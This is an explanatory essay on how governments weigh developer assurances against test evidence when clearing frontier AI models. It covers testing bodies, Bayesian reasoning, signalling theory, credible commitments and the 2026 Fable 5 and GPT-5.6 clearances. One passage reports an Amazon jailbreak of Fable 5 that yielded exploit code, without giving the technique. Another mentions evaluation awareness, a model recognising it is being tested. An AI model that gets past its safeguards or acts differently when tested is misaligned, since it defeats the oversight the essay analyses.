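# Assurances and evidence in government decisions to allow AI releases

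## How governments come to decide on AI releases, and what they are told

The company that builds an AI model usually decides whether to release it. For a few of the most capable models, a government also takes part in the decision because the model might help someone do serious harm. Officials then have to judge a system that the developer knows far better than they do. They rely partly on the developer's assurances, for instance that the model is safe or that the company will report misuse. They also consider test results. A company's report on its own tests is partly an assurance and partly a test result, which is one reason people confuse the two.

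The models in question are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The threshold therefore rises as the technology improves, and an unchanged model can drop out of the category. The think tank counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders.

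The danger of hacking drew the US government into decisions about AI releases in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April, can find security flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that a hospital or a bank can use this ability to find and patch flaws, but an attacker can also use it to shut the hospital down.

Developers try to serve the first kind of user and stop the second with safeguards, measures to keep a model from giving harmful help. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Much of the argument about whether a model is fit to release is about how hard jailbreaks are to find and how much harmful help they unlock. Testing before release can't fully confirm that the safeguards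 work, because nobody can try every prompt that someone might use.

### The forms a decision can take

Approval before release is the strictest form, and American law requires it for the riskiest medical devices. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a class III device needs "premarket approval to provide reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness". A device falls in that class if it sustains life, matters greatly to health or may pose an unreasonable risk, and if there is too little information to show that lighter controls would be enough.

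An informal request to delay has no legal force of its own. In June 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, saying it was "starting with a limited preview" at the US government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes the statement, along with an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

Registration requires less of both the maker and the state. The maker tells the state that a product exists and who is responsible for it, and the state records this without judging the product. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Classification Procedures* list registration among the "general controls" on American medical devices. Registration can become more restrictive, though. The James Madison Institute, a think tank wary of government vetting, argues that China turned its registration process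 for AI into a licensing regime and now holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

A government can withdraw a model from the market and later reinstate it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and both models were back on 1 July. In such cases officials decide twice, and the second decision depends on whether anything has changed since the first.

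The last form is release by default, with penalties afterwards. Class I medical devices, the least strictly regulated of the three American classes, need no premarket approval, and the government steps in later if a product turns out to be, for example, adulterated or misbranded. On paper, the United States treats AI models similarly. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of frontier models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interpreted the clause as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", an idea then circulating in Washington and named after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines and devices.

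Commentators disagree about how voluntary the scheme is in practice. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls worked as a threat to every other developer, making the scheme in effect a licensing system. The Brennan Center was less sure. Four days after the withdrawal, it wrote that developers could apparently still release a model over the government's objections, but knew they might face legal and financial backlash. In *Trump's shadow AI policy*, Axios described case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which is consistent with both views.

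The form of government involvement determines who has to show what. An applicant needs evidence to get permission when approval is required before release, while officials need evidence to justify intervening when release is the default. An informal request doesn't establish who has to show what, and the developer may not know what would satisfy the people making it.

### Who does the testing for governments

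Two public bodies come up repeatedly. The first is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026), NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI examines models before and after public release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased. According to CyberScoop, a trade news site, the tests cover offensive hacking skills and help with building biological or nuclear weapons, among other dangers.

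Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to find out what a model could do for somebody who has got past the safeguards, but they need the version that the public will use to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

CAISI tests AI models, but others decide whether they can be released. Its parent agency, NIST, speaks of "driving voluntary product improvements". Another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the order to suspend Fable 5.

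The centre has also had an unsettled year. In a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August, Congressman Khanna (2026) complained that one head of CAISI had lost the post after four days in April and that the next, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the White House had asked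 officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office.

This means that outsiders can read less of CAISI's findings and that its staff work closer to the people who make the political decision. Much of the account rests on unnamed sources, and none of it shows that CAISI got a test wrong.

The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its access to new models is uncertain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. It is unclear whether American policy played a part. The US government completed its framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders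 cannot tell whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Whatever the reason, a government without the power to demand access can test only the models that developers provide.

### What a government may be offered

Two definitions help here. An assurance, in the sense that matters most for these decisions, is a statement by an applicant that its system is safe, or that it will behave in a certain way, offered without the means to check it. Evidence is an observation that would probably have come out differently if the system were unsafe. What developers and testers put in front of officials runs from one to the other, and on its face it goes from weak to strong roughly like this:

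1. A general statement, such as "we built this model responsibly". It is so loose that hardly any event could prove it false.
2. A specific commitment, which is a promise about future conduct, for example to report misuse to the government within a set number of days. An outsider can at least tell when the company has broken it. Many real promises fall somewhere between this and a general statement. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that technology executives signed an accord of their own in September 2026. A Deadline headline, which Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reproduced, has the phrase "morally binding" for the pact, and that suggests a company would face no legal penalty for breaking it.
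3. A signed attestation, a statement about present facts that usually carries a legal penalty if it is false. American device rules cast this net wide. The Code of Federal Regulations counts as a "statement of material fact" anything that tends to make a device's safety look "more probable", and even "silence or an omission" can amount to a false one.
4. The developer's own test results. Sometimes these arrive inside a safety case, a structured written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
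5. An outside audit, in which somebody other than the developer checks the system, the tests or the company's records.
6. The state's own tests, of the kind that CAISI runs.
7. Records from actual use, showing what happened once people had the product in their hands.

The assurances are ordered by how much the developer has to lose by being wrong, from the general statement (least) to the attestation (most). The tests are ordered by how independent the tester is of those who profit, from the developer's own tests to the state's. Records from use come last because nobody has to guess whether a test resembled real conditions.

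Still, this ranking is a starting assumption to check against what has happened in practice, and it could fail in several ways. A promise backed by a ruinous penalty may deserve more weight than a careless test. Government testers work against a deadline (the June order gives them at most 30 days) and may see less than a developer who has had the model for months. An "outside audit" can consist of somebody reading the developer's own results. Records from use come too late for a first release, unless a limited preview like the one for GPT-5.6 produces some. The items can also address different questions. No test today can show that a company will report misuse next year, so for some purposes a government can get only a promise, whose value depends on what backs it.

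### What "assurance" means, and to whom

Three groups use the word "assurance" differently. For an applicant, it is a promise or a declaration, as above. For accountants, it is a service in which an auditor compares someone else's statement with agreed criteria and reports a conclusion, with "reasonable assurance" if the work was thorough and "limited assurance" if it was lighter. For a regulator, "reasonable assurance" can be the conclusion that the law requires before a product may go ahead. "The government received assurances that the model was safe" fits the applicant's sense, but someone used to licensing law could easily read it in the regulator's sense.

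American law on medical devices is unusually explicit about what evidence the regulator may rely on. A manufacturer may submit any form of evidence to the FDA, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), in wording still in force, the agency may count only "valid scientific evidence" when it decides whether a device meets the "reasonable assurance" standard for safety and effectiveness. To establish safety, that evidence must "adequately demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury" from the device's intended use, and the probable benefits to health must outweigh the probable risks.

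The rule then lists the material that qualifies: well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, objective trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and "reports of significant human experience with a marketed device". It excludes isolated case reports, random experience, reports too thin for scientific evaluation, and "unsubstantiated opinions". A maker's bare statement that its device is safe therefore cannot support the finding, but the maker's own studies can if they are good enough, since nothing in the passage requires outsiders to do the work.

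The FDA may consider the excluded material only when identifying a device whose safety is questionable. An isolated report can therefore raise a doubt that only proper evidence can settle. This matters when officials withdraw a product because of a tip and later have to decide whether to allow it back.

The same rule makes each manufacturer responsible "to assure that adequate, valid scientific evidence exists" and to give that evidence to the FDA, which draws the conclusion. "Assure" here just means "make sure".

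Nuclear law also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance", but applies it more broadly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of operating license*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may license a reactor only "upon finding", among other things, reasonable assurance that the operator can run the plant "without endangering the health and safety of the public" and that the activities "will be conducted in compliance with the regulations". The second finding is a forecast of how the company will behave, and the commission may not simply take the company's word for it. The NRC's *Common standards* direct it to the operating procedures, the facility, the equipment and other technical specifications, which together must provide reasonable assurance "that the applicant will comply".

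A regulator can also make the finding in stages. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*, the Supreme Court upheld a provisional construction permit that rested on "a finding of reasonable assurance in the record" that a reactor of the general type proposed could operate at the site without undue risk. The commission could wait to make its definitive finding until the company applied to operate the plant. The operating-licence rule has nothing like the FDA's list of what counts as evidence and what does not.

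For frontier models in the United States, the public has neither a list nor a required finding to read. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the framework was unpublished, and it remained so when Conner wrote in mid-October. That same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned against accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The public can look up the standard that the FDA had to meet to approve a medical device, but not whether officials had to reach any finding before clearing an AI model, or whether a developer's promise would have been enough.

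## What makes a test informative and a promise credible

Without a published standard, anyone judging a clearance has to choose their own. They can use a fairly simple calculation to decide how much weight to give test results. For a promise about the developer's later conduct, they have to check whether the developer would lose by breaking it.

### How far a result should move an official

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a statement or a test result is. It is the chance of seeing the result if the system is safe, divided by the chance of seeing it if the system is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means that safe and unsafe systems produce the result equally often, so it doesn't help tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system is safe after the result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio.

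Suppose officials begin with a 10% chance that a system is unsafe. Of 1,000 such systems, 900 would be safe and 100 unsafe. The developer then states that the system is safe. Every developer of a safe system would say so, and so would 99% of the developers of unsafe ones, a few because they are lying and probably more because they don't know their system is unsafe. Of the resulting 999 statements, 99 would be about unsafe systems, so the statement lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to about 9.9%. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.99, or about 1.01. Officials learn almost nothing from the statement, even though most of the developers who make it are right.

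Suppose instead that the system passes a test that catches 90% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. Of the thousand, 855 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones would pass, so the chance that this one is unsafe falls to about 1.2%. The ratio of the safe systems' pass rate to the unsafe systems' pass rate is 0.95 divided by 0.10, or 9.5. If the test catches only half of the unsafe systems, 50 of them pass along with the 855 safe ones, and the chance is about 5.5%.

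The chance that a passing system is unsafe therefore depends heavily on the catch rate and hardly at all on the false-alarm rate. Even if the test wrongly failed 20% of safe systems, only about 1.4% of the systems that passed would be unsafe. But the false-alarm rate does affect what a failure means. Under the better test, 90 unsafe systems and 45 safe ones would fail, so a third of the systems that officials blocked for failing it would be safe.

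Officials often won't know the catch rate. Testers can estimate it by deliberately weakening a model's safeguards and checking whether the test detects the change, though this covers only the flaws they thought to plant. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also lower the rate without anyone noticing.

The result also depends on the officials' initial estimate. If they had started at 50%, passing the better test would leave a 9.5% chance that the system is unsafe, roughly what the earlier officials assumed before any testing. A second test of the same quality would cut the 1.2% to about 0.1%, but only if it misses different systems from the first. Running the same prompts again adds very little information. These calculations don't determine how low the chance must be before release, which depends on how bad the harm would be.

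The calculation also needs a claim that evidence could count against. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, brought this idea into AI governance as "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can argue about with evidence. Their sample claims include a promise to follow specified data-usage protocols and a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests". An auditor could check whether a developer followed the protocols, but it's hard to say what an auditor would look for to check the second promise. They thought such vagueness was perhaps the most serious obstacle to checking what AI developers say.

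*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) approaches the same problem through "fakeability", meaning how easily a developer can signal good intent without doing what the signal is supposed to show. Fakeability corresponds to the bottom number of the ratio, because an unsafe developer would send an easily faked signal nearly as often as a safe one would.

### Talk that costs nothing

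Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and faces no direct penalty for lying, and the listener can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Cheap Talk* cover the two extremes. If speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener can do no better than ignore what the speaker says.

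An AI developer's interests only partly match those of officials. It doesn't want its model to help shut down a hospital, but it probably wants a wider or earlier release than officials would choose. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when interests partly match like this, the better-informed side in effect reports only which broad range the truth falls in.

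In a simple version of their model, each system has a safety score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. Officials want to allow a release exactly as wide as the score, and the developer always wants it 0.1 wider. Exact reports of the score therefore can't be credible. If officials took reports at face value, a developer with a score of 0.5 would report 0.6. Officials would learn to discount the report, and the developer would inflate it further.

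A report of only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" can still be credible, however. Officials respond with the middle of the reported band, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose score is exactly 0.3 wants a release of 0.4, which is equally far from both. A developer with a lower score wants a release closer to 0.15, so it does best by truthfully reporting "below 0.3". If developers wanted releases at least 0.25 above their scores, even a two-band report would not be credible, and officials should ignore it.

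When a developer tells officials only that it is "confident" in a model's safety, that vague statement may be all it can credibly convey, given how far apart the two sides' interests are, rather than a sign of carelessness. Asking for a more detailed statement won't help much. Officials would do better to narrow the gap in interests or ask for something they can verify.

Verification changes how officials should interpret silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the models that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose officials know that every developer has a score out of ten from a standard test. A developer with a ten will show it. Officials can then infer that anyone still hiding a score has at most a nine, so developers with nines show theirs too. This continues until officials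 can infer that any developer who stays silent has the lowest score.

This works only if officials know that the result exists. A developer that might plausibly never have run the test can stay quiet without revealing anything.

The same paper treats lying that has no downside and lying that is impossible as the ends of a continuum. Most of what a government receives from developers, such as a signed attestation, belongs in the middle, where lying is possible but has a downside for the developer.

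### Signals that cost something

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how doing something difficult can convey information that words can't. In his model, employers can't directly see which applicants are able. A degree can be informative, even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as less able applicants would find it so much harder to earn that the job wouldn't be worth the effort.

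An AI developer could do something similar by offering to pay outside hackers for every serious jailbreak they find before release. Suppose an early release is worth $10 million. A developer with good safeguards expects to pay out $1 million, while one that knows its safeguards are poor expects to pay $20 million. Only the first gains by making the offer, so the offer is evidence of good safeguards. Officials would learn nothing from a $5 million gift to a university, because it costs both developers the same and either would make it to win approval. Even a large expense is informative only if it would cost a dishonest developer more than an honest one.

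Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea of costly signals to governments in a crisis and distinguished two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they pay up front, for instance by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they ensure that they will suffer later if they back down, usually by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between signalling and commitment. Sinking costs signals what leaders already intend, while tying hands changes what they will later find worthwhile.

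An AI developer that has spent $30 million on a misuse-monitoring team has shown that it took monitoring seriously last year. But the money is gone whether or not the company keeps the team, so having spent it gives the company no reason to keep the team next year. A contract that penalizes the company for cutting the team would give it that reason.

In a 2023 brief, CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, applied four kinds of costly signal from political science to AI. Public commitments to test models tie the sender's hands, and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. The other two are installment costs, which the sender will keep incurring (for example, by submitting to continued verification), and reducible costs, which the sender incurs up front but can recover over time (for example, by investing in models whose workings can be interpreted).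 In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested the four types in experiments and found that all of them could raise credibility when the costs were high, and that reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

The classification is useful but overstates the credibility of some commitments. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if some audience notices a breach and acts on it. CSET warned that commercial actors may think about these costs differently from governments.

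Posting a hostage is a more direct way to commit oneself. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, used the word for something of value that a business partner puts at risk to support an exchange. *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of research on the idea, starts from a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. If the second player voluntarily posts a large enough hostage, abusing the trust is no longer in that player's interest, so the first player has a reason to trust.

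The hostage can also compensate the victim of a breach, and the willingness to post one may reveal something about whoever posts it. For a company, the obvious hostage is a cash bond. The bond should be held by someone who doesn't profit from seizing it unfairly, or honest companies will refuse to post it.

### When breaking a promise costs more than keeping it

A credible commitment is a promise that the promiser would lose more by breaking than by keeping. Call the gain from breaking it G. For a promise to monitor misuse, G might be the salaries that the company saves by dismissing the monitors. Call the loss if somebody catches the company L, and the chance of that p. A company that breaks the promise gains G for certain and loses pL on average. So, if money is all it cares about, it keeps the promise only if

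p × L > G.

Suppose the company would save $20 million by breaking its promise, the penalty is $50 million and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the company breaks its promise. The government can reverse this by raising the penalty above $200 million or the chance of detection above 40%. At 50%, for example, the expected penalty is $25 million.

Better detection is often more practical than larger penalties, because a company can't lose more than it has. A start-up with $50 million has no more to fear from a $200 million fine than from a $50 million one. The chance p has to be the chance that a breach is both discovered and punished, because officials may find a breach and let it go if they depend on the model themselves or would be embarrassed to admit that they had cleared it too easily.

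If inspectors have a probability f of wrongly accusing a company that keeps its promise, then keeping the promise also has an expected cost, and the condition becomes (p − f) × L > G. With the $50 million penalty and a 50% chance of detection, a 20% chance of wrongful accusation means that breaking the promise raises the expected penalty by only $15 million, which is less than the $20 million gain. This is another reason vague promises fail. If nobody can say what would breach a promise of "responsible deployment", p and f are close together, and even an enormous penalty does little to deter a breach.

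Both G and the company can change after the promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identified two such changes that make this difficult. In the "power shift problem", the promiser later becomes so strong that the old penalties look trivial. In the "type shift problem", the promiser's intentions change, perhaps because different people take charge.

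Both difficulties arise for companies much as they do for states. A safeguard that costs a developer $20 million in lost sales this year might cost ten times as much next year, and a new chief executive or owner may care less about the promise.

Patell and Guest conclude that breaking a promise has to bring a loss larger than the gain that even an aggressive promiser would see in breaking it. Otherwise such a promiser can pretend to be restrained, wait, and then break the promise. Officials who apply this condition should therefore estimate the gain as the worst developer they consider plausible would see it. For some promises, no realistic penalty will be large enough.

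The paper also discusses "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make a promise difficult or impossible to break. For instance, a developer might send misuse alerts straight to a government office through a system that the company can't switch off on its own. Officials would then need a promise to report much less, because they could test whether the system works.

### How a court weighs promises

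Courts have had to judge whether governments' promises are credible in deportation cases. European human rights law forbids a government to deport someone to a country where they face a real risk of torture. From 2005, Britain tried to deport foreign terrorism suspects by obtaining written assurances from the receiving states that they would treat the suspects properly. The European Court of Human Rights (2012) considered Jordan's assurances about Omar Othman, also known as Abu Qatada. It accepted that they would protect him from torture, but blocked his deportation because of a real risk that a Jordanian court would use evidence obtained by torturing others.

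Anderson and Walker (2017), in *Deportation with Assurances*, a review for the British government, reproduce the eleven factors that the court listed. The first six concern the quality of the assurances, and the other five concern whether the receiving state's practices make them reliable:

1. whether the court has seen the terms;
2. whether they are specific or vague;
3. who gave them, and whether that person can bind the state;
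4. whether local authorities can be expected to respect what the central government has promised;
5. whether the treatment in question is legal or illegal in the receiving state;
6. whether the promising state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights;
7. how long and strong the relations between the two states are, including the receiving state's record of keeping similar promises;
8. whether diplomats or other monitors can objectively verify compliance, with unfettered access to the person's lawyers;
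9. whether the receiving state has an effective system of protection against torture, cooperates with international monitors, and investigates and punishes offenders;
10. whether it has ill-treated this person before;
11. whether the sending state's own courts have examined the assurances.

Most of these factors also apply to a developer's promises. Officials can ask whether the terms are public, whether the person who signed can bind the company, whether its cloud partners and subsidiaries will comply, and how well it has kept earlier promises. Membership of the Convention has no obvious counterpart. The court didn't assign points to the factors or require a minimum number, so two careful judges could apply the list and reach different conclusions.

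Anderson and Walker considered the eighth factor, verification, the key one. That fits the condition above, since without verification the chance of detecting a breach is close to zero. But Walker noticed that the court hadn't mentioned enforcement. A government that discovers a breach can refuse to deport anyone else to the same country, but this probably hurts the sending government more than the one that broke its word, because the sending government wants to be rid of the suspects. A government that wants its agencies to have a leading AI model would be in a similar position if it had to punish the developer by banning the model.

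A promise's credibility also depends on what is promised. The judgment in *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom* quotes the Supreme Court of Canada on why a promise not to execute someone is generally more reliable than a promise not to torture. An execution follows a legal process that outsiders can watch, whereas torture is illegal and a government may not control the officials who do it. A developer's promise to publish a report by 1 March is like the promise about execution, because outsiders can check on 2 March whether the report was published. A promise that engineers will never override a safety alert under deadline pressure is more like the promise about torture, because outsiders would struggle to detect a breach and the developer may not fully control its engineers.

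Many human rights bodies reject such assurances altogether. The judgment records the view of Louise Arbour, then the UN's human rights commissioner, that monitoring an individual after deportation was unlikely to work because torturers are skilled at hiding what they do and victims are afraid to talk. The Institute of Race Relations' *Abu Qatada decision causes alarm* added that neither government had an interest in investigating a breach thoroughly and that there were no sanctions if a breach occurred. Anderson also heard from several sources that specific assurances are either ineffective or redundant, because a state that can guarantee one prisoner's safety should be able to guarantee everyone's.

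Some failures support the critics. Sweden sent two Egyptians home, relying on assurances from Cairo, and two UN committees later found that it had broken international law. In one of the cases, diplomats first visited the man five weeks after his return, when the most dangerous period was over, and didn't insist on seeing him in private.

Britain's record is mixed. It deported only eleven people under the policy, nine to Algeria and two to Jordan. In Jordan a local organisation with 14 full-time staff monitored the men, and the work took up about half of one British embassy employee's time. Jordan still breached the arrangements for Othman's trial in more than one way, though its courts acquitted him.

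Algeria would not accept an independent monitor. When Anderson visited in 2014, the British embassy didn't know where any of the nine men were. The ambassador relied on Algeria's assurances and never doubted that Algeria would honour them. The embassy's lack of bad news was very weak evidence that Algeria was keeping its promises, because the embassy would have heard about as little if Algeria had broken them. In 2016, a British tribunal ruled that verification in Algeria was not robust enough.

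Anderson nevertheless rejected the view that governments should never use assurances. He argued that a state may keep a specific promise to a friendly government more readily than a general treaty, and that a promise can have wider effects. A Jordanian prison governor told Anderson that when he had to stop hooding prisoners sent from Britain on their trips to court, he stopped hooding the other prisoners too.

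That seems a fair answer to the claim that assurances are always useless, but it doesn't address the critics' objection about secret conduct, where a promise is hardest to verify and a government needs it most.

### Three cases that are hard to classify

A developer can make its promise to report misuse credible by posting a bond that it forfeits if it fails to report. The bonded promise may look like a mixture of assurance and evidence, but the bond provides no evidence about whether the model is safe.

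Officials can learn something about how risky a developer believes its model is by requiring a bond that the developer forfeits if the model causes serious harm. Suppose the bond is $100 million and the release is worth $30 million to the developer. A developer that thinks harm has a 10% chance expects to lose $10 million and will post the bond, while one that thinks the chance is 50% expects to lose $50 million and won't. Officials still don't learn whether the belief is correct, because an overconfident developer with an unsafe model will post the bond too.

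A true test result is still evidence when the developer has chosen which result to show, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a developer runs ten tests like the earlier one, each catching 90% of unsafe systems but missing different flaws, and shows officials only one that the system passed. An unsafe system would pass at least one of the ten about 65% of the time, and a safe one almost always would. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 6.7%, but officials who take the result at face value would think it was 1.2%.

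The remedy, which follows from the argument about silence, is to require the developer to tell officials which tests it will run before it runs them. The officials will then know that nine other results exist and can ask for them.

An official finding is an assurance, not evidence, to people who know of it only through the developer. Suppose a government agency runs the better test and keeps the result private, and the developer announces that the agency found no serious problem. The officials who have the report can rely on the full 9.5 ratio, but everyone else has only the developer's word that favourable evidence exists.

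A developer's word that its system passed is less informative when more developers who failed would also announce a pass. If a fifth of them would, developers would announce passes for 864 safe systems and 28 unsafe ones out of the thousand, and the chance that this one is unsafe would be about 3.1%. If all of them would, the chance returns to 10%. An agency that publicly corrects false claims discourages developers from making them. One that has stopped publishing, as CAISI reportedly did in June 2026, discourages them less. Findings can also lose their qualifications before they reach the public. For example, a finding that testers discovered no serious jailbreak in two weeks can easily be reported as a finding that the model is safe.

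### Whether evidence is just trust in someone else

One could object that evidence is only an assurance from a different person. An official who reads a test report has to trust the testers, who in turn have to trust that the developer gave them the same model it will release and that their own software works.

Few people who rely on a test have run it themselves, and the ratio can account for this. If there is a one-in-five chance that a testing body would pass anything, 28 of the 100 unsafe systems get through instead of 10, and a pass leaves a 3.1% chance that the system is unsafe instead of 1.2%. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who might misreport a result. A pass from a testing body that is certain to pass everything adds no information, even if the body is official.

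The conclusion doesn't follow, because the people whom officials have to trust differ in what they gain from a favourable answer and in how easily others can expose a false statement. The 3.1% falls below 1% if a second body, independent of the first and just as fallible, also passes the system, but it stays the same if the developer repeats its own statement. Officials can also split a safety claim into smaller ones, so that one person checks which model the testers received and another reruns a sample of the prompts.

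Brundage and colleagues compare this with air travel. Passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it, rather than its publicity about safety. Even these safeguards sometimes fail, as crashes shortly before the paper had shown. Brundage and colleagues wanted outside auditors for AI, with governments and others holding the auditors to account. Each added check must itself be trusted, but it can also make a false result harder to produce, which is enough reason for officials to prefer evidence to a bare assurance.

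### What no test before release can cover

A test before release examines a model as it is at the time of testing. Afterwards, people find new jailbreaks, the developer changes the model, and customers connect it to tools the testers never saw. Suppose a safe model has a 1% chance each month that somebody finds a serious new way around its safeguards. Over a year, that comes to about 11%, far more than the 1.2% chance of a flaw that remained after the better test. Whether the developer notices and repairs the problem quickly may then matter more than the original test result.

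Usually only the developer can monitor and repair a released model, since it has the usage records and controls the updates. Testers can check that it has a working monitoring system and enough staff to run it, and they can stage an attack and time the response. But these tests show only that the company is able to do the work, and it could dismiss the whole team a month later. The return of Fable 5 in 2026 rested partly on promises about later conduct, which a better test could not have replaced.

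Officials can still reduce how much they take on trust. A company's past behaviour is some guide to its future behaviour, provided that somebody could have noticed breaches. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's incentives are also evidence about how it will behave, so officials can investigate the detection-and-loss condition before they accept a promise. They can ask what the company would save by breaking the promise, who would find out, and what would happen then. They can also replace a general promise to monitor with dated reports and access to records, so that a later inspection can find a breach. Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims can't be verified, and for these they look to governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

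## The American clearances of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, following new tests and new promises. Outsiders' knowledge of why it did so, and of why it later stopped objecting to a full release of GPT-5.6, comes from letters that reporters saw, the companies' announcements and a few public remarks by officials.

### An order with no pass mark

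Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days from 2 June to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft set this window at 90 days.

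The order has no pass mark and no procedure for a model that tests badly. Its disclaimer of licensing means only that the section on frontier models doesn't itself authorise a licensing requirement, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department relied on one of those powers, export control, ten days later. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) overstates the disclaimer when it says the order "explicitly barred mandatory government licensing".

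Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, weeks before the framework was complete. The two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that do defensive security work.

The US government had already helped to test Fable 5. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that American officials, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic didn't break the hours down by tester, so the government's share is unclear.

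A person close to the company went further and told Reuters that the government had approved the release. iTnews carried the story as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The source had an obvious interest in saying so, and no official has confirmed the claim on the record. If the claim is accurate, the government changed its mind within three days.

### Three days on the market

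Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Trump administration officials and Anthropic disagree about how much the jailbreak revealed. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials maintained that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

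This disagreement matters more than whether a jailbreak existed. Anthropic had warned at launch that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so officials needed to know how far this one reached. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being poorly protected. If testers can find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of well-protected models and in every poorly protected one, finding one would raise that chance to only about 10.5%. If a jailbreak that opens a model's full abilities turns up in 2% of well-protected models and 50% of poorly protected ones, finding one would raise the chance from 10% to about 74%.

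According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. The technique therefore probably worked, but it is unclear whether the NSA also checked how much the technique unlocked.

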